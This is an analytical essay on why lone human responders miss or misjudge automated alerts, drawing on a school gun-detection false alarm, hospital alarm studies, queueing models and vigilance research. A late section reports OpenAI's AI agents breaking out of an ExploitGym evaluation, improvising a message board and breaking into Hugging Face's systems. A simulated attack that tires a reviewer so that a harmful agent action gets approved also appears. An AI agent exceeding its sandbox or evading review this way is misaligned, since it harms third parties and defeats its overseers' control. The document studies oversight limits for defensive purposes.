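On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting with friends for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had a bag of Doritos, and Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. The software gave a confidence of 90%, according to a lawsuit that four of the students filed in November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*). Omnilert's staff looked at the image and passed it on.

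Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out for review at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, two of the school system's safety officials and a school-safety specialist from the county police had examined and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. That officer called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

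The lawsuit alleges that officers, many with their guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no gun. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The Baltimore Banner reports that fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and found that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, rather than the bag alone. It found no racial bias, but Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part.

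The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as another text message. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook that message. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking with police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

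Omnilert first said that the system had "operated as designed" (CBS News, *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). This is true in a narrow sense, since the software flagged an object and people reviewed it within two minutes. But the design also included the notifications, which allowed a cancelled alert to bring armed police. After the lawsuit, the company apologised and told TMZ that a cancelled alert has to stay cancelled (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

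The principal would have learned more from the past record of these alerts than from a confidence of 90%. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring service had filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 led to such a call. The software was not simply wrong about all the others, since some were replica guns or objects worth a closer look. Still, the principal might have checked again before calling if the alert had included the fact that fewer than one in a hundred of these alerts had needed police.

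### Making a cancellation reach everyone

A cancellation has to reach everyone who is still acting on the alert, including people who heard about it from someone else. At Kenwood, this became harder each time someone passed the alert on. The lawsuit alleges that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot, which he forwarded to the police. A screenshot doesn't update when reviewers cancel the alert. By the time the first officer set out, the description had changed from a possible gun that needed checking to a person with a weapon.

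The police department received the alert, and one of the three people who cancelled it was from that department, but officers still went to the school. The inspector general also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to the Baltimore television station WMAR.

The software can make this mistake less likely. The link in the message should open a page that shows the alert's current status and, if it has been cancelled, displays "cancelled" across the image at every level of zoom. Each alert should also have a number that a dispatcher can use, before sending officers, to check whether the reviewers still consider it open. This check matters most because it works even when the caller has only a screenshot.

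The inspector general recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and holding training twice a year. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations, and it had already retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025. Training is probably the weakest of these measures, because it relies on people remembering a procedure during what they believe is an emergency.

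Sending fewer copies should help more. Baltimore County Public Schools says that only the central safety staff validate or cancel alerts, and that other administrators receive notifications "for awareness purposes". A principal who receives one sees what may be an armed student and has no decision to make, but many people in that position would feel they had to do something.

If the three reviewers were among the fifteen recipients, twelve other people could have restarted the response. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If 2,000 alerts had each gone to twelve such people, there would have been 24,000 chances to overlook a cancellation, so the error could eventually happen even if each person made it very rarely.

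The simplest change would be to send copies for awareness only after the reviewers have decided. Most recipients would then never hear of an alert that the reviewers had cancelled. But if the gun is real, people could die during a two-minute delay; the shooting at Antioch lasted 17 seconds. Someone in the building who can lock doors should therefore receive the alert immediately, with a message that asks them to do so and states who is deciding whether to call the police. People with nothing to do in those two minutes can wait for the reviewers' decision.

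Reviewers can also cancel a real alert by mistake, and a principal who can see the student may know better than an official looking at a picture. Staff need a way to reopen a cancelled alert, preferably through the people who cancelled it. The school system now tells administrators with concerns to contact its director of school safety or its director of schools. The principal at Kenwood had already tried to reach the safety staff, so this will work only if the directors respond.

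## One responder: availability and workload

Many monitors send their alerts to one person. That person is part of the system, like the camera and the model, and may be unavailable for hours at a time.

The responder may be asleep, have no phone signal, or be dealing with another alert, like a warehouse guard who has gone to put out a burning bin. The event that triggers the alert can also make the responder unreachable. Carbon monoxide can knock out the only adult in a house before the alert arrives, and a storm that floods a cellar can also cut off the phone network.

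Suppose a responder sleeps eight hours a day and doesn't wake for 30% of the alerts that arrive in that time, or 10% of all alerts. Suppose also that the phone is out of reach 5% of the time. The responder then notices 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of alerts. If the monitor detects 90% of fires, the responder notices alerts for 77% of fires, or 60% if the fires all start while the responder is asleep. Even these figures are too high if the fire itself can stop alerts from reaching the responder.

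Companies that run large online services plan for missed calls. *DeepTriage* (2020), a paper on incident handling in cloud services, describes software that calls the engineer on duty about an urgent incident and tries a second engineer if the first doesn't acknowledge it. Engineers probably miss enough calls to make a backup worthwhile, but the rule doesn't show how many they miss. The engineer who acknowledges an incident can also be on the wrong team. A large service may have hundreds or thousands of teams, and an incident often passes through several before it reaches the one that can fix it.

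### Response times in hospitals

Hospital researchers have directly measured response times to alarms, though these alarms are triggered by fixed limits on readings such as heart rate, not by a language model. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) studied a Dutch newborn intensive care unit with private rooms. Each nurse usually cared for two infants and carried a handheld device that received every critical alarm. Cameras in the rooms of ten infants captured 5,451 critical alarms.

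When no nurse was in the room, one entered within 90 seconds after only 26% of alarms. The median time for these responses was 55 seconds. The figures for the ten infants imply that about 47% of all critical alarms, including those that sounded with a nurse already in the room, had no nurse present at any point in the first 90 seconds.

Many of these non-responses were probably deliberate. When the nurse was elsewhere, the typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds and the typical slow-heartbeat alarm six seconds, so many alarms ended before anyone could have walked to the room. Nurses said they first looked at the handheld device and used what they knew about the infant to decide whether to go. But the cameras covered only the infants' rooms, so they could not show whether an absent nurse had decided to wait or was busy with another infant.

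There was also very little time to respond. Joshi and colleagues cite research that links oxygen shortages of more than 60 seconds in very premature infants to death and disability. The equipment waited ten seconds before raising a low-oxygen alarm, so even a typical prompt response came about 65 seconds after the reading fell below the limit.

In total, 52% of the nurses wanted alarms to go to a colleague while they were preparing medication or caring for a patient, but they rarely told that colleague before starting these tasks. A system that relies on responders to report that they are busy will often send alerts to someone who can't answer.

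A team led by Christopher Bonafide at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia analysed more than 500 hours of video of 38 nurses. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that almost all of the 11,745 alarms were valid but only 50 were critical. The median response time for all alarms was 10.4 minutes, but nurses reached the critical ones in about a minute on average. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses responded fastest when they had only one patient and were early in their shift.

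The recordings contain more than 20 alarms an hour. At that rate per child, a nurse caring for three children who spent one minute on each alarm would have more than an hour of work every hour. The nurses had to delay responding to most alarms, and on average they chose well which to answer first. They also knew the children and could compare several sources of information. Someone who receives a text message about a distant camera has much less information, and may stop believing the messages after enough false alarms.

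A response can also be ineffective. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive care nurses, the nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms before they were given a manual and 53% afterwards. Ineffective responses included silencing an alarm without looking for its cause. Monitoring software could easily record that as an acknowledgement. About 60% of the alarms came during morning shifts, when doctors' rounds, procedures and visitors also kept the nurses busy.

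### When the only responder is a parent or friend

Chat services that notify someone about a user in distress often rely on a person who, unlike a nurse, is neither trained nor on duty. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that each account can have one trusted contact, who may not be available right away. OpenAI tells contacts that they are not expected to act as crisis responders, and tells users not to rely on the feature alone for safety. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a teenager's account can likewise link to only one parent or guardian at a time. Either can end the link, but the parent receives a notice if the teenager does.

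The process OpenAI describes for trusted contacts ends when the notification is sent. The contact doesn't have to acknowledge it, and there is no second contact to try. Suppose ChatGPT flags a conversation at one in the morning and reviewers finish in 50 minutes, within the hour that OpenAI aims for. The contact is asleep and reads the message at half past seven, five hours and 40 minutes after it was sent. OpenAI requires an email address for the contact and strongly recommends adding a phone number, which matters at night because an email is unlikely to wake anyone.

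The list of contacts can also be out of date. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says that the support team can take up to a week to remove a contact who asks to be removed. During that week, the only contact on record may no longer want the role.

A notification reveals something very private, which is a good reason to limit the number of contacts. A user might be willing to let one friend know but not three. A friend who calls the next morning may still help a great deal if the distress lasts for days, but the arrangement is much less suited to immediate danger. It can also fail if the only contact is the wrong person, such as a parent whose conflict with the teenager caused the distress.

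OpenAI and Meta have both recognised that alerts need another route when life is in danger. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was still working out when to contact emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes alerts to parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. Staff first check every flagged conversation between the teenager and Meta AI, and Meta alerts the parent if the teenager's intent is unclear.

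In July 2026, Meta was still building a way to alert emergency services about conversations with Meta AI. It already alerted them about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and had done so more than 19,000 times in the previous year. Emergency services have staff on duty at night, but a false alert can send responders to the home of someone who is not in danger.

### How long an alert waits for a busy responder

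A responder who is awake and within reach may still be handling an earlier alert. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for controlling AI agents that must refer some decisions to people, uses a standard queueing formula to calculate the mean wait:

W = P(wait) ÷ (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of responders, μ (mu) is the number of alerts each can handle in an hour, and λ (lambda) is the number that arrive in an hour. P(wait) is the probability that every responder is busy when a new alert arrives. With one responder (c = 1), P(wait) equals λ ÷ μ, the share of time that person is busy.

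Suppose six alerts arrive an hour and each takes eight minutes. One responder can handle 7.5 an hour and is therefore busy 6 ÷ 7.5 = 80% of the time. The mean wait is 0.8 ÷ (7.5 − 6) = 0.53 hours, or 32 minutes. The share of alerts that wait longer than a time t is:

P(wait) × e^(−(cμ − λ)t)

With one responder, an estimated 71% of alerts would wait more than five minutes. With two responders sharing the queue, that share would fall to 11%, the probability of any wait to 23%, and the mean wait to 1.5 minutes.

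| Responders | Alerts an hour | Minutes per alert | Time each responder is busy | Mean wait | Wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 3 minutes | 17% |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 53% | 9 minutes | 40% |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 80% | 32 minutes | 71% |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 93% | 112 minutes | 90% |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 40% | 2.7 minutes | 19% |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 40% | 1.5 minutes | 11% |

The wait rises steeply as the responder runs out of free time. It more than triples when alerts increase from six an hour to seven, and at 7.5 or more an hour the queue grows without limit. Halving the time per alert helps almost as much as adding a second person, which is another reason to send the responder a complete message.

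Besanson argues that when the queue is saturated, halving the number of requests helps more than adding staff. For a single responder, the formula gives the opposite result. Halving the alerts from six an hour to three reduces the mean wait to 5.3 minutes, while adding a second responder reduces it to 1.5 minutes. Reducing alerts may still be the better choice because it costs less, and one extra person makes less difference to a large team.

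Besanson also compares the mean wait with how long an action can still be undone. This is too lenient, because many alerts wait longer than the mean. In one of Besanson's examples, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for approval. If one person received four such requests an hour and each took eight minutes, the mean wait would be nine minutes, just inside the limit. But 30% of the requests would wait more than ten minutes for attention, and 56% would still be undecided by then. These figures assume that expired requests stay in the queue; removing them would shorten the wait for the others. A designer should therefore set a target for the share of alerts that people resolve within the time budget.

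If the wait is too long, one of Besanson's remedies is to escalate earlier, which gives the responder more time for each case. But Besanson also notes that escalating more readily sends the responder more cases and lengthens the queue.

### Bursts during an emergency

The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random and independently, that responders take them in the order they arrive, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones. If every alert took exactly eight minutes, the mean wait with one responder in the main example would halve to 16 minutes.

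The assumption that alerts arrive at random is a bigger problem. If they did, at six an hour, five or more would arrive in the same ten minutes only about 0.4% of the time. But one fire visible to five cameras can produce five alerts in a few seconds. If each alert takes eight minutes to handle, the last would wait 32 minutes even if the responder was idle at the start, and it might come from the camera that shows someone trapped. A real fire also takes longer to handle than a false alert, and the responder may have to leave the screen to fight it. An average from quiet weeks is therefore a poor predictor of the wait during an emergency.

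Software can merge the five alerts into one, but if it merges too much, it can hide a second fire, as the cooldown did in the warehouse. Software can also put urgent alerts first. In the example with one responder and a mean wait of 32 minutes, a rare urgent alert would then wait 6.4 minutes on average, because the responder would still finish the current case. If the responder dropped that case at once, the wait would almost disappear. Both rules depend on correct triage, because if the language model wrongly marks a real fire as low priority, its alert will wait longer than if alerts were handled in order of arrival.

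### Alarm limits in control rooms

Refineries and power stations, where alarms also come from fixed rules, have had to limit the number of alarms for decades. The British industry guide EEMUA 191 and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 give broadly similar targets for one operator. An average of about one alarm every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day, is likely to be acceptable, and two every ten minutes is about the most an operator can manage for long. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood.

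One alarm every ten minutes is six an hour, the same rate as in the queueing example, where most alerts waited more than five minutes. The target is workable if each alarm takes little time. At two minutes per alarm, the operator would be busy 20% of the time and the mean wait would be half a minute. At eight minutes per alarm, the upper limit of 12 an hour would mean 96 minutes of work every hour. A monitor whose alerts require the responder to watch video and phone someone therefore needs a much lower limit. Even the budget of ten false alerts a day that Canale used for security teams, far below 150 alarms, would mean five hours of work if each alert took half an hour to investigate.

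The control-room targets are also for a trained operator on duty at a console, so they are a poor guide to how many messages a parent or shopkeeper can handle alongside everything else they have to do.

### Attention as a limited budget

A responder with a long queue may check each alert less carefully, which shortens the wait but causes more mistakes. Queueing models usually leave this out because they assume that every alert gets the same care. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit on careful review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. Beyond that limit, reviewers must skip some items or examine them less thoroughly. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had less time for each application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents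 were less valid on average. Fast acknowledgements can therefore indicate overload as well as good service.

Naito also calculates how long extra staff can keep up with a growing workload. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The argument concerns patent offices, courts and journals, which have little control over how much people submit. A site owner can stop adding cameras and questions, but a new question takes only a minute to type, so it would be easy to add too many.

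Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable with each case. No human reviewers took part. The cases are 125 actions that an AI coding agent might propose, such as deleting files, and Turan judged that 83 of them needed approval or blocking. A guard, which combines fixed rules with a language model, scores each action for risk and refers those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action during the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one on review number ℓ is:

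r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the share of actions that the guard referred:

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to refer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
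| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring every action to the reviewer made the simulated system less safe. As Turan acknowledges, this follows directly from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and measuring the effect would require a study with real people. The best referral shares, 64% to 72%, are a poor target for other systems because about 66% of the actions in this set needed a person's attention, while a fire monitor might see one real event in millions of frames. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, although a real one might after a break.

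The order of reviews matters a lot in this model. Even the most tired reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, while any that the guard lets through without review go ahead. Extra reviews therefore do harm only when they tire the reviewer before a dangerous action comes up. A monitor could reduce this harm by holding non-urgent alerts until the end of the shift.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by sending many harmless actions before a harmful one. Turan simulated this with C = 25. When the guard referred 88% of harmless actions, sending 50 first gave the harmful one a 40% chance of approval. When it referred only 26%, the attack failed with fewer than about 100. The simulation seems to assume that the guard always refers the harmful action, which becomes less certain as the threshold rises. Still, a burglar who could repeatedly set off a camera's alerts might wear out a lone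 responder in the same way before breaking in.

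## One responder: errors of judgement

A responder who is awake, free and looking at the alert can still make the wrong decision, by dismissing a real event or acting on a false alert. Researchers have studied four common causes: long watches, rare events, a history of false alerts, and too much trust in a system that is usually right. Most of the experiments used surveillance video, search images or simulated security alarms rather than alerts from a language model, so the effects may be larger or smaller for people responding to the monitors described here.

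### Long watches

In classic laboratory tests, people who watch for an occasional signal soon begin to miss it, and at least half of the eventual decline happens in the first 15 minutes. Professional camera operators may hold up better. *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) describes a test in which 42 full-time operators watched a 90-minute video for four kinds of behaviour. As a group, the operators did not get worse at detecting them.

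The researchers then recruited 31 novices and split the professionals into generalists and specialists, according to the kind of surveillance they did at work. The novices and generalists got worse during the video. The specialists maintained their performance for an hour and then improved. Because there were only 42 professionals, some of the difference between generalists and specialists could be due to chance.

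More troubling, participants detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. A guard watching the screens is therefore a limited backup for the monitor. If the monitor misses 10% of events and the guard independently notices half of those, 5% of all events still go unnoticed. The real figure would probably be higher, because an event that is hard for software to recognise, such as one far from the camera, is often hard for a person too.

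A companion paper on the same 73 people, *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, reports that their attention came and went during the video, in patterns that differed from person to person. How long a particular responder has been on shift is therefore a poor guide to whether they are paying attention.

A language-model monitor takes over the continuous watching, which should help. But a responder who judges dozens of alerts in a shift still has to stay attentive, and it isn't clear how their performance will change during the shift. Turan's simulated reviewer became less reliable with every case after the first few dozen, while Donald and colleagues' specialists did best at the end. A site could check this by comparing its responders' decisions early and late in their shifts.

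### Rare events

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as large a share of targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to this effect. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* examines it in moving displays, which are closer to live video.

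*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated how well people can tell targets from everything else from how much evidence they want before reporting one, since either could make them overlook a target. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence, with a standardized difference of 1.80, where 0.8 usually counts as large. Their ability to distinguish targets hardly changed, and the difference of 0.13 could easily be due to chance.

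The standard model for this is signal detection theory. It assumes that each image gives the viewer some amount of evidence, and that images with a target give more on average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′, and c is how far the viewer's threshold lies above the midpoint between them:

share of real events dismissed = Φ(c − d′ ÷ 2)

share of false alerts accepted = Φ(−c − d′ ÷ 2)

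Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies below x standard deviations. Suppose a responder with d′ = 2.5 judges 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real:

| Threshold | Real events dismissed | False alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint (c = 0) | 11 of 100 | 1,046 of 9,900 |
| Higher (c = 0.75) | 31 of 100 | 225 of 9,900 |

A responder who raises the threshold avoids about 820 unnecessary responses but dismisses 20 more real events. The higher threshold leads to fewer mistakes in total, but it is a bad choice if dismissing a real fire does more harm than about 40 unnecessary trips to look at a camera.

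The monitor's precision is the share of its alerts that are real. It was about 1% in the example with 100 cameras, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached Baltimore County's schools required a call to the police. Removing false alerts should save the responder time and make them less likely to dismiss real ones. The second benefit may be smaller than in the experiments, where people had to search for the target, because an alert can show the responder where to look.

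Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments that told people after each image whether they had been right. When almost every image contains nothing, almost all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A guard who walks to the camera after each alert and keeps finding steam gets the same kind of feedback. A responder who closes alerts from a desk may never learn which decisions were right, so feedback should shift their judgement less.

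The true effect is probably smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues could also obtain data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Most experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%, where many monitors operate.

A recent experiment by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) has a title that gives a different explanation, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images and examined how often participants' minds wandered. The two explanations may be compatible. A person whose mind has wandered and who answers "nothing there" by default will miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, which looks much like a higher threshold. But the remedies would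 differ. Breaks might help with wandering attention, while a reminder of the harm a dismissed fire can do might lower the threshold.

Most remedies have had disappointing results so far. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tested seven, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that improved detection was short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, and it also increased false alarms. That would be expected if the bursts lowered people's threshold for reporting a target without making them better at telling targets from other items.

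### After many false alerts

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alerts. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested its effect on 51 people, recruited mainly from computing mailing lists and security courses at a US university. The alarms came from a simulated rule-based detector, not a language model. Each alarm reported that the same account had logged in from two distant cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, in less time than it would take to travel between them. The user might innocently have been using a virtual private network, which can make someone appear to be somewhere else.

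Participants played junior analysts who had to dismiss each alarm or escalate it to a senior colleague. They had a guide to judging the alarms but got no feedback during the main task, and nobody told them how reliable the detector was. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in the set | 25 real, 25 false | 7 real, 43 false |
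| Real alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| Mean time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The experiment found no significant difference in the share of real alarms that people escalated, but this is weak evidence about the most dangerous part of alarm fatigue. The mean was nine percentage points lower in the group with more false alarms, and with only seven real alarms per person, the study could easily have failed to detect a real decline. The session also lasted less than an hour, while responders at work may receive false alerts for months. The lack of feedback may also have protected participants, if Caruso and colleagues are right about its effect.

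The share of escalations that were correct fell from 80% in the first group to 33% in the second, but this is weak evidence of poorer judgement because the second group received far more false alarms and fewer real ones. The average scores imply that the first group escalated roughly 28% of its false alarms and the second roughly 23%. If the first group had judged the second set of alarms as well as its own, only about 31% of its escalations would have been correct.

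The extra time is better evidence that frequent false alarms hurt performance. People took 37% longer per alarm when most alarms were false, perhaps because they saw too few real ones to learn what they looked like. If a lone responder is already busy 80% of the time, taking 37% longer per alarm would make the queue grow without limit.

Older experiments summarised in the same paper did find that people respond less to unreliable alarms. When researchers told operators that 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were correct, the operators responded to about that percentage of them. If 25% of alerts are real, and a responder who can't tell which ones acts on 25% of all alerts, the responder will ignore three quarters of the real events.

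When operators lacked the information to check alarms, some complied with every alarm and others ignored them all. Participants in the intrusion experiment could check each alarm against the guide, which may be why they kept finding most of the real ones. This is another reason to include the evidence in every alert, although evidence may not be enough if real events are extremely rare. The paper cites a study of malicious emails in which detection declined only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

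### When the monitor is usually right

When a monitor is reliable, responders may instead accept its false alerts without checking them, or assume that all is well when it raises no alerts. If 95 of 100 alerts are real and each takes four minutes to check, a responder spends 400 minutes finding five false ones, or 80 minutes for each. On most days, a responder who stopped checking would seem to do the job just as well and much faster.

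*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied who accepts plausible errors planted in a language model's answers. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 77 people used the model to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers recorded the participants' behaviour and compared those who accepted many of the errors with those who accepted few.

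People who accepted few of the model's errors read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently after checking the model's answer. Those who accepted many often skipped that first reading, copied whole paragraphs and kept going back to the model's answers. Some people hesitated over a false statement but still accepted it.

Careful readers may also have known more about the subject, so the comparison doesn't prove that careful reading prevented the errors. None of the tasks was an emergency either. Still, the comparison suggests testing an inexpensive change to an alert system, which is to show the responder the camera frame a few seconds before the model's verdict so that the responder forms an opinion first.

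The evidence is mixed on whether a model's written reason helps people catch its errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which studies how explanations affect fact-checking, cites earlier studies in which explanations helped people use AI advice more efficiently and others in which they increased over-reliance. Explanations and links to sources reduced over-reliance in some studies of information searches, even though few people inspected the sources.

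*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations, without improving the joint performance of person and AI. Explanations and sources can also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent text makes advice seem more credible, which may be part of the reason. The paper adds that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they are under mental strain, as a lone responder in an emergency would be.

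The results may conflict because some explanations are much easier to check than others. A responder can compare a description of smoke with the camera frame at a glance, but has to search the logs to find out whether a mail program caused a series of logins. A busy responder may accept the second explanation because it sounds reasonable.

Other changes have helped more consistently, though each has a drawback. *Is That Clear?* cites studies in which prompts to think before deciding reduced over-reliance, although people liked them less. Questions that made people reason about a model's answer helped them recognise flawed claims. An alert could show the question "What else could this be?" before the dismiss button appears, but this would slow every decision. People also rely less on a model's answers when these are worded with first-person uncertainty. That wording is useful only if it appears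 when the model is likely to be wrong, since otherwise people may distrust its correct answers too.

An earlier test of teaching people where a model tends to fail had a negative result, and *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why. One problem is that a person may correctly distrust the model and still be unable to solve the task alone. For example, a responder may know that the monitor confuses steam with smoke, but this doesn't help much if the picture is too blurred for a person to tell them apart. The responder also needs another way to find out, such as a second camera or someone close enough to look.

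### What changes when one person decides

A lone responder's first interpretation usually stands because nobody else examines it. Someone who has mistaken smoke for steam will tend to make the same mistake with the next frame. In Tsegai and colleagues' login example, the model dropped its wrong verdict only after the output of a separate call contradicted it.

A second person will not necessarily raise such an objection. Searching in pairs was one of the remedies that failed to stop people missing rare targets. Two people who see the same picture and both expect to find nothing may make the same mistake. A colleague who has different information, or whose job is to argue against the first decision, might help more, but the search experiments did not test that.

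The costs of the two possible mistakes are also unequal, and so is their visibility. Let p be the probability that the event is real, H the harm that stopping an operation now would prevent if it is real, and S the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when:

p × H > S

If a stop costs €10,000 and would prevent €1 million of damage, the responder should stop whenever the probability of damage is above 1%. At a probability of 5%, stopping is clearly right, yet on average 19 of 20 such stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. Each one leaves idle machines and annoyed colleagues, and everyone knows who ordered it, whereas waiting has no such visible effects when no damage follows. A responder who always waits will avoid an unnecessary stop 19 times out of 20, and may seem to have better judgement until damage occurs.

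Waiting also feels safer because the responder can still stop later, but only until the time budget runs out, and they often don't know when that will be. A responder alone on a night shift has no colleague or manager to share the blame for an unnecessary stop, so they may look for one more piece of evidence instead of deciding.

### Three alerts at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes three alerts around the incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit security flaws. The agents shared Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages.

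| Date | Alert | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Port sweep, a search for machines that accept connections | The activity came from an ExploitGym evaluation, which was using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Alert after Artifactory became unavailable | Someone or something had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Took the server offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
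| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests linked to Artifactory | Unexpected model behaviour in an ExploitGym evaluation | Began stopping the active evaluations about five and a half hours after the alert |

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. The 27 June alert reached people two weeks earlier, and they traced it to the right evaluation. OpenAI says that a "cybersecurity monitoring tool" raised the first alert and that "on-call response staff" gave the advice, but it doesn't say how many people were involved or what their reasons were. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the report for including essentially none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning.

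It is therefore impossible to tell whether any of the four effects played a part. One plausible explanation is that a port sweep seemed normal in a test of hacking skills. That would resemble the errors in Canale's simulation, where the models found innocent explanations for real attacks. The staff may also have had good reasons that OpenAI has not published.

The responders' findings seem not to have reached everyone who needed them. On 27 June the responders had linked the activity to an improvised message board, and another internal team had seen an agent using one around 26 May. But OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or why communication between the agents mattered. They may have judged the second alert to be a server break-in that staff could repair, not knowing it was part of a longer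 pattern.

The response to the second alert was much firmer, but it did not prevent the break-in. The evaluations resumed two days later, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again, so it is hard to know whether a stop on 27 June would have changed the outcome. If staff had repaired the first flaw and restarted the evaluation, the agents might still have found another. A longer stop, with time to examine the agents' behaviour as well as the server, would have been more likely to prevent the break-in.

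OpenAI's list of key events contains no alert between 5 and 19 July, so its responders had no alert to misjudge during the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the company learned of its agents' involvement a week after the event. That delay was a failure of detection. Staff did not connect the third alert with Hugging Face until 20 July, although Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in on 16 July and OpenAI had contacted it as a customer the next day.

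The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By 14:43, agents were reading stored passwords and keys in OpenAI's own systems. To prevent that, people would have had to understand the alert and act within two hours and 40 minutes. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI does not break down that period, so it may include time before anyone read the alert as well as time spent investigating it.

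The three alerts look like an obvious sequence to anyone who knows how it ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the alert of 27 June and the May observation among the warning signs that the company missed or did not act on before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Judging the decision of 27 June fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had investigated that summer and found harmless. The case for stopping was much stronger if there had been three than if there had been hundreds, since stopping for each of hundreds might have been impractical.

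## Second responders, time limits and default actions

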